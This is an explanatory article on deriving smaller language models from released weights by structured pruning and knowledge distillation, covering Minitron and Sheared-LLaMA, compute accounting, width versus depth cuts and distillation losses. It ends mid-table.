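# Pruning and distilling released large models into new smaller model families

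## What it means to derive a smaller model from released weights

In 2024 Nvidia cut Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters whose weights Meta had published, to about 4.5 billion parameters. Nvidia did not have access to the 15 trillion tokens of text on which Meta had trained the original. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan et al., 2024) describes how Nvidia removed parts of the network and then trained the remainder to imitate the full model.

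Released weights, or open weights, are a model's trained numbers, which its developer has published for anyone to download. The large model that supplies them is the source model, and the smaller model produced by cutting and retraining it is a derived model. Before Nvidia used this method, the Sheared-LLaMA project had cut Llama 2 7B down to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters. Developers outside Nvidia have also used the company's own recipe. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies it to a model for Polish.

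### Parameters, tokens and the parts one can cut

A parameter is one adjustable number in the network, and nearly all parameters are usually called "weights". A model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has 128,256 entries in Llama 3.1. At each position in a text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Training from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of tokens, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text.

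Llama 3.1 8B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and has a stack of 32 layers. Each token passes through the layers as a list of 4,096 numbers, and each position in that list is called an embedding channel. In each layer, 32 attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block with 14,336 neurons transforms each token's list separately. Depth pruning removes whole layers, while width pruning makes each layer narrower by removing heads, neurons or channels.

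A basic feed-forward block has two weight matrices, each with one row per neuron, so removing neuron 500 means deleting row 500 from both. Removing a channel is more awkward because the same 4,096 channels run through the entire stack, so matrices in every layer have to be trimmed. Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, call such linked parts coupled structures and say they must be removed together, because a partial cut leaves the model's intermediate results misaligned.

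### What the weights allow that an interface does not

Customers use most commercial models through an interface, sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back, sometimes with a few probabilities. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for one such interface, lists an option that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Anyone who has downloaded Llama 3.1 can get the probabilities of all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary.

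Anyone with the weights can also record a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. Customers of a closed model cannot do this, however many queries they send. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) used the activations of each head, neuron and channel on 1,024 text samples to decide what to cut. This required only forward passes, in which the model makes predictions without any change to its weights.

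Released weights can be copied, so a derived model starts with the source model's weights that remain after pruning. Sreenivas and colleagues tried both this and random weights, and confirmed that the copied weights are a far better starting point. Releases often leave out the training data, which causes some trouble in retraining but evidently hasn't prevented it.

### Three neighbouring techniques

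Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or layers, leaving an ordinary network with smaller matrices. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero if they seem unimportant. Wanda, a well-known method, drops small weights that have weak inputs. The matrices keep their dimensions but fill up with zeros. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the resulting pattern as a poor fit for standard routines, which are designed for dense blocks of numbers. Structured pruning immediately reduces memory use and running time on ordinary hardware. When Ma and colleagues removed a fifth of the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, one variant of their method cut memory use by a fifth and running time by about 11 percent.

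Quantization keeps all of a model's parameters but stores each at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size. A quantized copy of an 8-billion-parameter model still has 8 billion parameters, so there is no reason to ask whether it contains more knowledge than expected for a model with that many parameters. Developers can also prune a model and then quantize the result.

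Deriving a smaller model from released weights is most easily confused with fine-tuning an unrelated small model on a large model's written answers. The latter is the usual approach when the large model is closed, and *SODA* (2026) names GPT-5 and Claude as models from which a student can get only text. Researchers also call this distillation, usually "black-box distillation", but what passes from one model to the other differs greatly between the two techniques.

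In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts and trained existing Qwen and Llama models on them. On a test graded by another model, plain fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's score from 48.7 to 49.2, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. On a second set of questions, its score fell slightly. A more elaborate method, which trains a second network to distinguish the student's replies from the teacher's, reached 50.8 on the first test. These scores measure the quality of chat replies and are weak evidence of factual knowledge. The Qwen student started from its own pretrained weights and learned from GPT-5-Chat only through its answers, whereas a derived model also takes its starting weights from the source model.

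### Why a full distribution teaches more than one token

For derived models, knowledge distillation means training a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. When the student is a pruned model, the teacher is normally the original model before pruning. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015).

In ordinary training the target at each position is a single token: probability 1 for the word that came next in the text, 0 for everything else. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. Distillation replaces the target with the teacher's whole distribution:

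loss = − Σ p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a), summed over every token a in the vocabulary.

Minimising this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, because the two quantities differ only by a term that depends on the teacher alone. The divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from the other.

A training text might contain the sentence "She put the book on the shelf". For the last word, a good teacher model might give "table" 40 percent, "shelf" 25, "floor" 10, and "carrot" almost none. A student learning from raw text would need many similar sentences to work out those proportions, and each would adjust it towards whichever word that sentence used. The teacher supplies all the proportions at once. Hinton and colleagues found more generally that soft targets, such as these probabilities, carry much more information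 per training case than single correct answers, and that the corrections they produce vary much less from case to case.

In a simple experiment on handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted only the output bias for that class, the small network recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to that class for images of other digits.

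That result is relevant to anyone who hopes to keep a subject out of a derived model by leaving it out of the retraining text. The experiment covered only ten digit classes, so its figure should not be carried over to language models. But it shows that knowledge of an omitted subject can still reach the derived model, and a pruned model can also get that knowledge from the weights it inherits.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) measured the gain from distillation token by token in language models, using a teacher of 3.8 billion parameters, and found it largest on tokens that are hard to predict. A mathematical analysis in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) likewise suggests that distillation helps most where the correct label varies a lot. In experiments on images, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single top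 answer, and much of distillation's advantage on small datasets disappeared.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation, given enough tokens or compute. Distillation is more efficient only below a budget that grows with the size of the student, and only if a teacher already exists or will have other uses. Released weights meet the second condition because someone else has already trained the teacher. The students in the study started from random weights, so its thresholds do not apply directly to pruned models. Busbridge and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no consensus on why distillation works.

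### Two rules for counting compute

Comparing derived models with models trained from scratch requires a common unit, and the usual one is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied two approximations that almost everyone uses. For a model with N parameters and a text of D tokens:

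- a forward pass costs about 2 × N × D operations;
- training costs about 6 × N × D operations.

The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. *CWM* (2025) explains that this takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it needs gradients (the direction and size of each correction) for both the weights and the inputs. Together, the two passes take about six operations per weight per token. N leaves out the embedding parameters, the tables that link vocabulary entries to channels, which makes a noticeable difference for small models with large vocabularies. Llama 3.1 8B has about 7 billion parameters by this count, and Nvidia's 4.5-billion-parameter derivative has 3.7 billion.

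Distillation requires running the teacher as well as training the student. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) gives the total compute as 6 × N_student × D + 2 × N_teacher × D. In the Llama case, this is about 22 billion operations per token for the student and 14 billion for the teacher, so distillation uses roughly 1.6 times as much compute per token as ordinary training of the same small model. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) counts this overhead as a drawback of distillation. Comparing the two methods by token count alone leaves out the overhead and makes distillation look more efficient than it is.

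Both rules leave out the part of attention compute that grows with the length of the text. Under Kaplan's fuller formula, that part would add about 15 percent to the compute for a forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B at 8,192 tokens, the length Nvidia used. Busbridge and colleagues dropped the shortcut for this reason, since they were studying small models with long contexts. The shortcut is good enough for comparisons where the gap is a factor of ten or more.

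### Savings and hazards

Nvidia's first paper reported that a derived model needs up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model of the same size trained from scratch, though the figure depends on what one counts.

The other is about hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, which researchers measure through proxies such as the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP. Among models trained from scratch, smaller ones generally contain less knowledge, so parameter count is a rough guide to what a model is likely to contain. That guide might not hold for a derived model. Its weights come from a larger network trained on trillions of tokens, and its retraining pushes it towards that network's answers. But it has also lost much of the capacity in which the source stored facts, and obscure facts may be lost first. We can't tell from the method alone which effect is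 larger, so researchers need to measure the derived model's score and compare it with the score expected from a model of that size.

Whether derived models keep more hazardous knowledge than their size predicts matters more for released weights than for closed ones, because a release can't be undone. A company that finds a problem in a model behind an interface can restrict or withdraw the model. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can do neither, and anyone with the hardware can prune and retrain them years later for purposes the developer never considered. The derived models run on cheaper machines than the source model does. If they do keep more hazardous knowledge than their size predicts, a safety assessment that considered only the source model and the people able to run it will have underestimated how many people could get that knowledge.

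## Choosing the target shape and the parts to remove

Two models pruned from the same source to almost the same size can perform very differently, depending on which parts the developer removes. Nvidia pruned Llama 3.1 8B into two models of about 4.5 billion parameters. One keeps all 32 layers but makes each narrower, while the other keeps 16 layers at full width. After Sreenivas and colleagues retrained both on 94 billion tokens, the narrow model solved 41.2 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, and the shallow one solved 16.8 percent.

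The developer must choose the derived model's shape (its number of layers, heads, channels and neurons) and which parts of the source model to keep. Sheared-LLaMA fixed the shape first and used training to find the parts worth keeping. Minitron scored the parts first and then tried several shapes.

### Learning which parts to keep

In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) took their target shapes from small models that other groups had already trained, assuming that those groups had found a good balance between ability and speed. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, they copied the 32 layers and 2,560 channels of INCITE-Base-3B. Each attention head in Llama 2 is 128 numbers wide, so they used 2,560 / 128 = 20 heads. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they copied the 24 layers and 2,048 channels of Pythia-1.4B.

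They then gave every removable part a mask variable z, which multiplies the part's output, so z = 1 leaves the part unchanged and z = 0 removes its effect. Llama 2 7B needs one mask for each of its 32 layers, one for each of the 4,096 channels that all layers share, and one for each of the 32 heads and 11,008 feed-forward neurons in every layer. The total is about 357,000 masks, nearly all of them for neurons.

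Training works by small adjustments, which a switch with two positions doesn't allow. The hard concrete distribution makes them possible. At each step, the program draws a random number, shifts it up or down by an amount that training can adjust, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It then stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many draws therefore land on exactly 0 or exactly 1, so the mask behaves mostly like a switch. But changing the shift changes the odds smoothly, so training can move a head towards removal a little at a time.

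Left alone, training would have little reason to remove anything, since removal usually makes predictions worse. Xia and colleagues therefore added a penalty for missing the target shape. For the heads of a single layer it is

penalty = λ × (Σz − H) + φ × (Σz − H)²

where Σz is the sum of the layer's head masks and H is the target number of heads. The Lagrange multipliers λ and φ set the price of a violation. Training adjusts the weights and masks to make the total loss smaller, and at the same time adjusts the multipliers to make it larger. If all 32 heads are on and the target is 20, the penalty is 12λ + 144φ, and it keeps growing until switching heads off costs less than keeping them. At exactly 20 heads the penalty is zero whatever the multipliers are. Similar terms control the neurons, the channels and the layers.

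Every layer ends up with the same number of heads, which makes the model faster. An earlier method, CoFiPruning, let the number vary from layer to layer. At 2.7 billion parameters, its model had a perplexity of 7.0 just after pruning, compared with 7.7 for the uniform model. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a value of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.) But the uniform model generated 43 tokens a second, compared with 37 for the CoFiPruning model, and retraining it on about half a billion extra tokens closed the perplexity gap.

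LLM-Pruner, the method of Ma and colleagues, cannot remove layers or channels, so any large reduction has to come from heads and neurons. When Xia and colleagues used it to make a model comparable to their smaller one, the result had 32 layers and 4,096 channels but only 7 heads and 2,201 neurons per layer. After the same retraining, the LLM-Pruner model had slightly worse perplexity than theirs (7.09 against 6.85) and generated 43 tokens per second, while theirs generated 58.

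Learning the masks takes a lot of compute. Xia and colleagues used 0.4 billion tokens for it, and each step took about five times as long as a normal training step. At the speed they report for eight GPUs, learning the masks would take roughly eight hours. Using more tokens for pruning helps, but most of the gain disappears after retraining. In a test with about 5 billion tokens in total, they raised the pruning share from 0.2 to 1.6 billion. Perplexity straight after pruning fell from 12.99 to 8.04, but perplexity after retraining fell only from 7.46 to 7.08.

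### Scoring parts from forward passes

Muralidharan and colleagues wanted to avoid this cost, and in particular to avoid computing gradients on a very large model, so they score each part by its activations on their 1,024 text samples. In the formulas below, X is the input to the block, and the sum runs over the samples (the batch) and over the token positions within each sample (the sequence):

- attention head i: score = Σ ‖Attn(X·W_Q,i, X·W_K,i, X·W_V,i)‖₂
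- feed-forward neuron i: score = Σ X·(W₁,i)ᵀ
- embedding channel i: score = Σ LN(X)_i

W_Q,i, W_K,i and W_V,i are the head's query, key and value matrices. The head's output at each position is a vector, and the double bars denote its length. W₁,i is row i of the block's first weight matrix, and its product with the input is the neuron's response. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, and the channel's score is calculated from its entry after rescaling. Muralidharan and colleagues add up the scores across layers, rank the parts and remove the lowest-scoring ones. They also add some of what the removed heads computed to the remaining heads, which improved accuracy.

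Some ways of combining the numbers worked better than a plain sum. Nvidia tried nine combinations on its Nemotron-4 15B model, each time cutting it to an 8-billion-parameter shape without retraining. On Nvidia's own data, the best combination took the mean of the absolute values over the sequence and then the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) over the batch, which gave a loss of 7.18. Using the mean for both steps was almost as good, at 7.21, while using the L2 norm for both gave 8.73 and using the variance for both gave 10.55. After retraining on 1.8 billion tokens, the best combination was still ahead of using the L2 norm for both steps.

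The L2 norm and the mean can rank the same neurons differently. Suppose one neuron averages 2 on each of four samples, while another averages 0 on three of them and 6 on the fourth. The first has the higher mean over the batch (2 versus 1.5), but the second has the higher L2 norm (6 versus 4). The L2 norm therefore favours parts that respond strongly to a few texts, which could help a derived model keep material on uncommon subjects. However, Muralidharan and colleagues chose it for its slightly lower loss, and their test doesn't show whether it helps keep such material.

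Layers need a different score. One option is Block Importance, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of the list of numbers passing through it:

BI(i) = 1 − average of [ X_i · X_i+1 / (‖X_i‖ × ‖X_i+1‖) ]

Here X_i is the input to layer i and X_i+1 is its output. A layer that barely changes the direction of its input scores close to 0. The other method removes one layer at a time and measures how much the perplexity rises. This takes a separate run for each layer, while Block Importance scores all the layers in a single pass. The perplexity method did slightly better in the Minitron tests, with a loss of 2.155 after retraining, compared with 2.177 for Block Importance.

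These scores rank the parts but don't determine how many of each to keep, so Muralidharan and colleagues ran a search. For the 8-billion-parameter target, they allowed 29 to 32 layers, 32 or 48 heads, four feed-forward widths and five channel counts, giving 160 combinations. Only 15 came within 5 percent of the target size. The 4-billion-parameter target had 18 such candidates. They retrained every candidate on 1.8 billion tokens, or 400 steps, and compared the losses. The ranking of the 8-billion-parameter candidates kept changing until about step 300, so a shorter trial could have picked the wrong shape. Fifteen trials use 27 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the 94 billion used for the final model.

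Both winning shapes kept all 32 layers. The 4-billion-parameter one has 3,072 channels and 9,216 neurons per layer, and Sreenivas and colleagues reused both widths for Llama 3.1 without repeating the search. They kept all the attention heads because trimming only neurons and channels had given better accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that distillation recovered much less of the lost accuracy when the width cut fell mainly on attention heads.

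### Llama 3.1 8B, matrix by matrix

The width cut and the depth cut shrink Llama 3.1 8B to the same size. The width cut reduces the model from 4,096 channels to 3,072 and from 14,336 neurons per layer to 9,216. The depth cut removes 16 of the 32 layers and leaves the number of channels and neurons per layer unchanged.

Each layer has four attention matrices. The 32 query heads are each 128 numbers wide, so the query matrix turns a token's 4,096 channels into 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers. The key and value matrices are smaller because every four query heads share one key head and one value head, which leaves 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers each for keys and values. The output matrix maps the result back to the 4,096 channels. The feed-forward block in the Llama family has three matrices (gate, up and down) instead of the basic two, and each connects every channel to every neuron. The model also has two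 vocabulary matrices outside the layers, one at the input and one at the output.

| Matrix | Llama 3.1 8B | Width cut | Depth cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8M | 3,072 × 4,096 = 12.6M | 16.8M |
| Key | 4,096 × 1,024 = 4.2M | 3,072 × 1,024 = 3.1M | 4.2M |
| Value | 4.2M | 3.1M | 4.2M |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8M | 4,096 × 3,072 = 12.6M | 16.8M |
| Gate | 4,096 × 14,336 = 58.7M | 3,072 × 9,216 = 28.3M | 58.7M |
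| Up | 58.7M | 28.3M | 58.7M |
| Down | 58.7M | 28.3M | 58.7M |
| One layer | 218.1M | 116.4M | 218.1M |
| All layers | × 32 = 6.98B | × 32 = 3.72B | × 16 = 3.49B |
| Two vocabulary matrices | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 = 1.05B | 2 × 128,256 × 3,072 = 0.79B | 1.05B |
| Total | 8.03B | 4.51B | 4.54B |

The normalisation weights add less than a million parameters, too few to affect the totals. Researchers usually call both the depth cut and the width cut 50 percent cuts, which is roughly true of the layers. Either one shrinks the whole model by only 44 percent, because the depth cut leaves the vocabulary matrices untouched and the width cut removes only a quarter of them.

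The two cuts remove nearly the same number of parameters from the feed-forward blocks, 2.9 billion for width and 2.8 billion for depth. They differ more in attention, where the depth cut removes half of the weights and the width cut removes a quarter while keeping every head.

### Narrower or shallower

Muralidharan and colleagues compared the two on Nemotron-4 15B. They pruned the model in four ways and retrained each pruned version for 1.8 billion tokens. In the table, distillation loss measures how far the pruned model's probabilities diverge from the original model's, and validation loss is the ordinary loss on real text.

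| Parts removed | Distillation loss after the cut | Distillation loss after retraining | Validation loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and heads | 5.07 | 0.42 | 2.101 |
| Layers, neurons, heads and channels | 5.35 | 0.38 | 2.062 |
| Neurons, heads and channels | 6.33 | 0.37 | 2.049 |
| Layers only | 8.35 | 0.49 | 2.155 |

The model that kept all its layers but had fewer neurons, heads and channels finished with the lowest loss. It began well behind two of the others and overtook the mixed version after about 200 steps. The model with the best start finished third. The model that had only layers removed was last throughout, although it was larger than the best model, with 9.39 billion parameters against 7.74 billion. Its final loss of 2.155 corresponds to a perplexity of 8.6, compared with 7.8 for the best model.

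That test put depth pruning at a slight disadvantage because it removed the 16 layers with the lowest individual scores. For Llama 3.1, Sreenivas and colleagues compared this method with removing one continuous block of layers. On Winogrande, a set of two-choice questions on which guessing scores 0.5, the model scored exactly 0.5 without the 16 individually least important layers and 0.595 without layers 16 to 31. The gap persisted through retraining, probably because an individual score measures the effect of removing one layer while all the others remain to compensate, and here half the layers were gone.

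Even with the better choice of layers, the depth-pruned Llama did worse than the width-pruned one. On MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 58.7 percent against 60.5, a small gap compared with the one on GSM8K. After Nvidia trained both models to follow instructions, the depth-pruned model was slightly ahead on MMLU, 61.2 to 59.9, but still behind on GSM8K, 71.1 to 79.8. Removing layers seems to have hurt step-by-step problem solving much more than factual recall.

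How lasting the damage is depends on the training that follows pruning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned Nvidia's published depth-pruned checkpoint with a different procedure and got only 23.9 percent on GSM8K. On MBPP+, a programming test, the model kept about a third of the original's score. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence, since the checkpoint differs from its own experiments in several ways. Nvidia's 71.1 percent came after fine-tuning on maths and code, so the ability could evidently be recovered.

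Width pruning also mostly outperforms depth pruning in other kinds of model. *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026) compared the two under one protocol on models that control robots. Before any retraining, the depth-pruned versions of one model failed every task, while a width-pruned version 45 percent smaller than the original still succeeded 54.4 percent of the time. Width pruning also did better at every point after retraining. The paper's explanation is that removing a layer destroys everything it computed, while narrowing layers keeps the most useful heads and channels at every depth. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found width pruning ahead before fine-tuning, by 2.2 percent overall on one model but by 31.5 percent on tasks that require a written answer.

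In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the Llama 3.1 8B design on 200 billion tokens, cut it in half by several methods, and retrained each result on 50 billion tokens. The width-pruned (narrow) model averaged 66.3 percent on eight tests, and the depth-pruned (shallow) one averaged 64.4. When they trained the same two shapes from random weights on those 50 billion tokens, the shallow one was slightly ahead, 60.7 to 59.9. At that budget, at least, the narrow model's advantage after pruning came from the weights it inherited rather than from its shape.

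*Compression Trinity* (2026) halved Llama 2 7B and two Gemma 2 models by both width and depth pruning. It found no significant gap in the early retraining curves, and depth was sometimes ahead, even though the width-pruned models had more parameters because only their feed-forward blocks had shrunk. However, those models kept all their channels, and in the Minitron experiment the version that kept its channels did worse than the one that lost some. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026), which estimates what each layer contributes in combination with the others, reports lower perplexity than three width-pruning methods on Llama 2 7B. I would give this result less weight because it rests on perplexity, for reasons explained below.

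The one clear advantage of depth pruning is speed. A model runs its layers one after another, so fewer layers take less time. Nvidia found that the depth-pruned model averaged 2.7 times the throughput of Llama 3.1 8B, while the width-pruned one averaged 1.8 times. Developers who care most about accuracy have good reason to start with width pruning, at least for source models of up to about 15 billion parameters, the range covered by most of the evidence.

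### How much the scoring method matters

Newer scoring methods try to correct two weaknesses in activation scores. One is that a small activation can still have a large effect on the output. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) builds on SliceGPT, an older method that blends the channels into new combinations and drops the least active ones. It also estimates how much removing each combination would change the model's final probabilities. With a 10 percent cut to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, adding this estimate lowered the divergence from the original model's probabilities from 0.75 to 0.40. The gains on tasks were smaller. At a 20 percent cut, GSM8K accuracy rose from 74.0 to 75.1 percent.

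The other weakness is that the scores depend on the calibration text, the samples that the developer runs through the model. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) corrects for this and reduces the perplexity of a half-size Llama 2 7B from 262 to 61, but a model with a perplexity of 61 still predicts text very poorly.

Both results describe models before any long retraining, and retraining removes much of the difference between scoring methods. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) shows this for pruning individual weights. Once the remaining weights had been adjusted to compensate for the removed ones, the gap between crude and sophisticated scores shrank as models got larger. Xu and colleagues found something similar for structured pruning. After 50 billion retraining tokens, three methods that score parts differently (FLAP, Minitron's width pruning and Sheared-LLaMA) finished within 0.6 points of each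 other, and all three beat depth pruning by at least 1.5 points. For a developer who can do that much retraining, the shape probably deserves more attention than the scoring method.

The calibration text may also affect which subjects a pruned model retains, so two models of the same shape, cut from the same source, can differ in this respect. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama models using general text, maths problems or a mixture, and found that text from the subject of interest was the best guide to what to keep. They tested only one subject and retrained on only a few million tokens.

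### One large cut or several small ones

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, remove a few neurons or layers, fine-tune the model briefly, and repeat until it is small enough. They cut Llama 3 8B to 5 billion parameters by removing two layers and 7,000 neurons from each remaining layer. Its GSM8K score fell from 54.7 to 52.5 percent. When they made the whole cut at once, with the same data and the same 12 hours of recovery training, it scored 44.6. For Gemma 2 9B, the gradual version scored 70.6 and the single cut 58.7. Removing 5 percent at a time gave an average accuracy 9 percent higher than removing 10 percent at a time.

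Gradual pruning made the largest difference with Qwen 2.5 7B, where recovery used reinforcement learning. The gradually pruned model reached 84.9 percent on GSM8K, close to the original's 85.7, while every model pruned in one go scored 0. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it has nothing to reward when a model produces only incoherent text.

The fine-tuning data and the tests were both mostly maths. Gemma's GSM8K score rose from 70.0 to 77.6 in the first few rounds, which can only be due to the extra fine-tuning. The comparison with a single cut is fair because both versions had the same data, but "no loss" relative to the original overstates the result. The tests also provide little evidence about whether the model lost knowledge of history or biology.

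Muralidharan and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier. They removed 16 layers from Nemotron-4 15B one at a time, with 1.8 billion tokens of distillation after each, and compared this with removing all 16 at once and distilling for about the same total. Removing them all at once worked better, even when the gradual version got 86 billion tokens, nearly three times as many. Recalculating the scores partway through a cut made no difference. When they trimmed the channels in one, two or four stages, all three models ended with a loss of 1.92.

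The amount of retraining probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues had only hours of retraining on four GPUs, which is too little for a model to recover fully after losing 40 percent of its parameters at once. Recovery is much more likely with 30 billion tokens of distillation. Even then, very deep cuts may work better in stages, since Nvidia got better results going from 15 to 4 billion parameters by way of an 8-billion-parameter model. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral also worked in stages, cutting Mistral Small 3.1 to 14, then 8, then 3 billion parameters and distilling after each cut.

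Salim and colleagues offer a possible reason why large cuts are risky. They scored the importance of a model's parts before and after pruning and compared the two rankings. The rankings correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 after a 10 percent cut, but only 0.69 to 0.77 after a 50 percent cut. The most and least important parts mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved. A developer who removes half the model at once is therefore choosing among the middle-ranked parts using scores that the cut makes out of date.

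### How a bad cut shows itself

A very bad choice of parts to remove is obvious immediately. When Ma and colleagues removed a fifth of LLaMA 7B by discarding the parts with the smallest weights, perplexity rose from 12.6 to 582. It rose only to 27.5 when they chose the parts at random, and to about 19 when they used their gradient-based score. Small weights are evidently a poor sign that a part is unimportant.

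Less extreme cases are harder to judge, because perplexity and loss can rank models in the wrong order. In the Llama 3.1 experiments, removing scattered layers gave a lower loss than removing a block, but resulted in chance-level accuracy on Winogrande. Ma and colleagues found a similar mismatch with LLaMA 13B. After brief fine-tuning, the model pruned by weight size had a worse perplexity than the randomly pruned one, 21.0 against 16.8, but a better average on seven tests, 62.1 percent against 59.8. A better check is to retrain for a few hundred steps and then use tests that require written answers. The maths scores of the two Nvidia models show how much a multiple-choice test can miss.

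Test scores taken right after pruning can also mislead by understating what a model knows. Salim and colleagues pruned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by increasing amounts and found that its ability to follow instructions failed first. At a 30 percent cut, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and it could hardly produce correctly formatted output. Knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly, and at a 50 percent cut the model still had more than half of its original accuracy. They conclude that much of the apparent loss is probably a failure to answer in the expected form, or to answer at all. If so, a low score on a test of hazardous knowledge just after pruning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, since retraining may restore the model's ability to express it.

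## Retraining the pruned model

Retraining can make a broken pruned model useful again, but it often doesn't restore all of the original's performance. Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model, solves about 61 percent of the problems from three recent years of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. *ReCal* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removed a quarter of the model's parameters, and the score fell to 2 percent. After the pruned model was trained to imitate the original, the score rose to 42 percent.

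Developers have retrained pruned models in two main ways. Nvidia trains the pruned model to match the original model's next-token probabilities. The Sheared-LLaMA project used ordinary next-token training and changed the mix of text during training.

### Copying the teacher's probabilities

When Nvidia retrained the pruned Llama 3.1 8B, each training step used 1,152 passages of 8,192 tokens. The full-size teacher and the pruned student process the same passages, and at every position each assigns a probability to all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The training program measures the gap between the two distributions, averages it over all positions, and adjusts the student's weights to narrow it. Each step covers about 9.4 million tokens, so the 94 billion retraining tokens took roughly 10,000 steps. Some projects retrain for much longer. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes a model that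 was distilled on a trillion tokens after the first of three rounds of pruning.

The gap is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_teacher(a) × log [ p_teacher(a) / p_student(a) ], summed over every token a.

"Forward" means that the teacher's probabilities weight the terms. Reverse divergence swaps the two models, so that the student's probabilities do the weighting. With a vocabulary of only three words, the two work out like this:

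| Next word | Teacher | Student | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.173 | 0.230 |
| shelf | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.538 | −0.090 |
| floor | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.041 | 0.061 |
| Sum | | | 0.324 | 0.201 |

The student's main error is that it gives "shelf" far too little probability. If that probability drops further, to 0.005, and "table" gains the difference, the forward divergence triples to 0.98 but the reverse divergence rises only to 0.33. Training on forward divergence therefore strongly pushes the student to recover any continuation that has high probability under the teacher, including those that pruning has nearly erased.

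The slope of the forward divergence with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Here that is +0.20 for "table", −0.25 for "shelf" and +0.05 for "floor". Training moves each logit the opposite way, so it raises "shelf" and lowers the other two. If the passage continued with "table", ordinary training would instead raise "table" and lower "shelf". In Nvidia's version, the actual next word has no effect on the loss, and the text only supplies contexts in which the student can copy the teacher.

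Developers can also divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 3 would flatten the teacher's probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23. Muralidharan and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3, and got the best results at 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. According to *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia kept the temperature at 1 and used the same forward divergence when it cut a 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* credits a flatter distribution with preserving Polish word forms. Nvidia's tests neither support nor rule out this claim.

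Muralidharan and colleagues also tried keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. Accuracy dropped significantly when they kept 100 or fewer, and keeping more was no better than using the full vocabulary. So an interface that returns 20 tokens per position would probably be a poor substitute for the teacher's weights.

### Other losses

In the Minitron experiments, Muralidharan and colleagues compared several ways of measuring the gap, using an older Nvidia model, Nemotron-3 8B. In four of the five runs, they added the ordinary next-token loss.

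| Training loss | Validation loss | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token + mean squared error | 2.144 | 9.01 |
| Next-token + reverse divergence | 2.140 | 9.01 |
| Next-token + cosine similarity | 2.134 | 8.97 |
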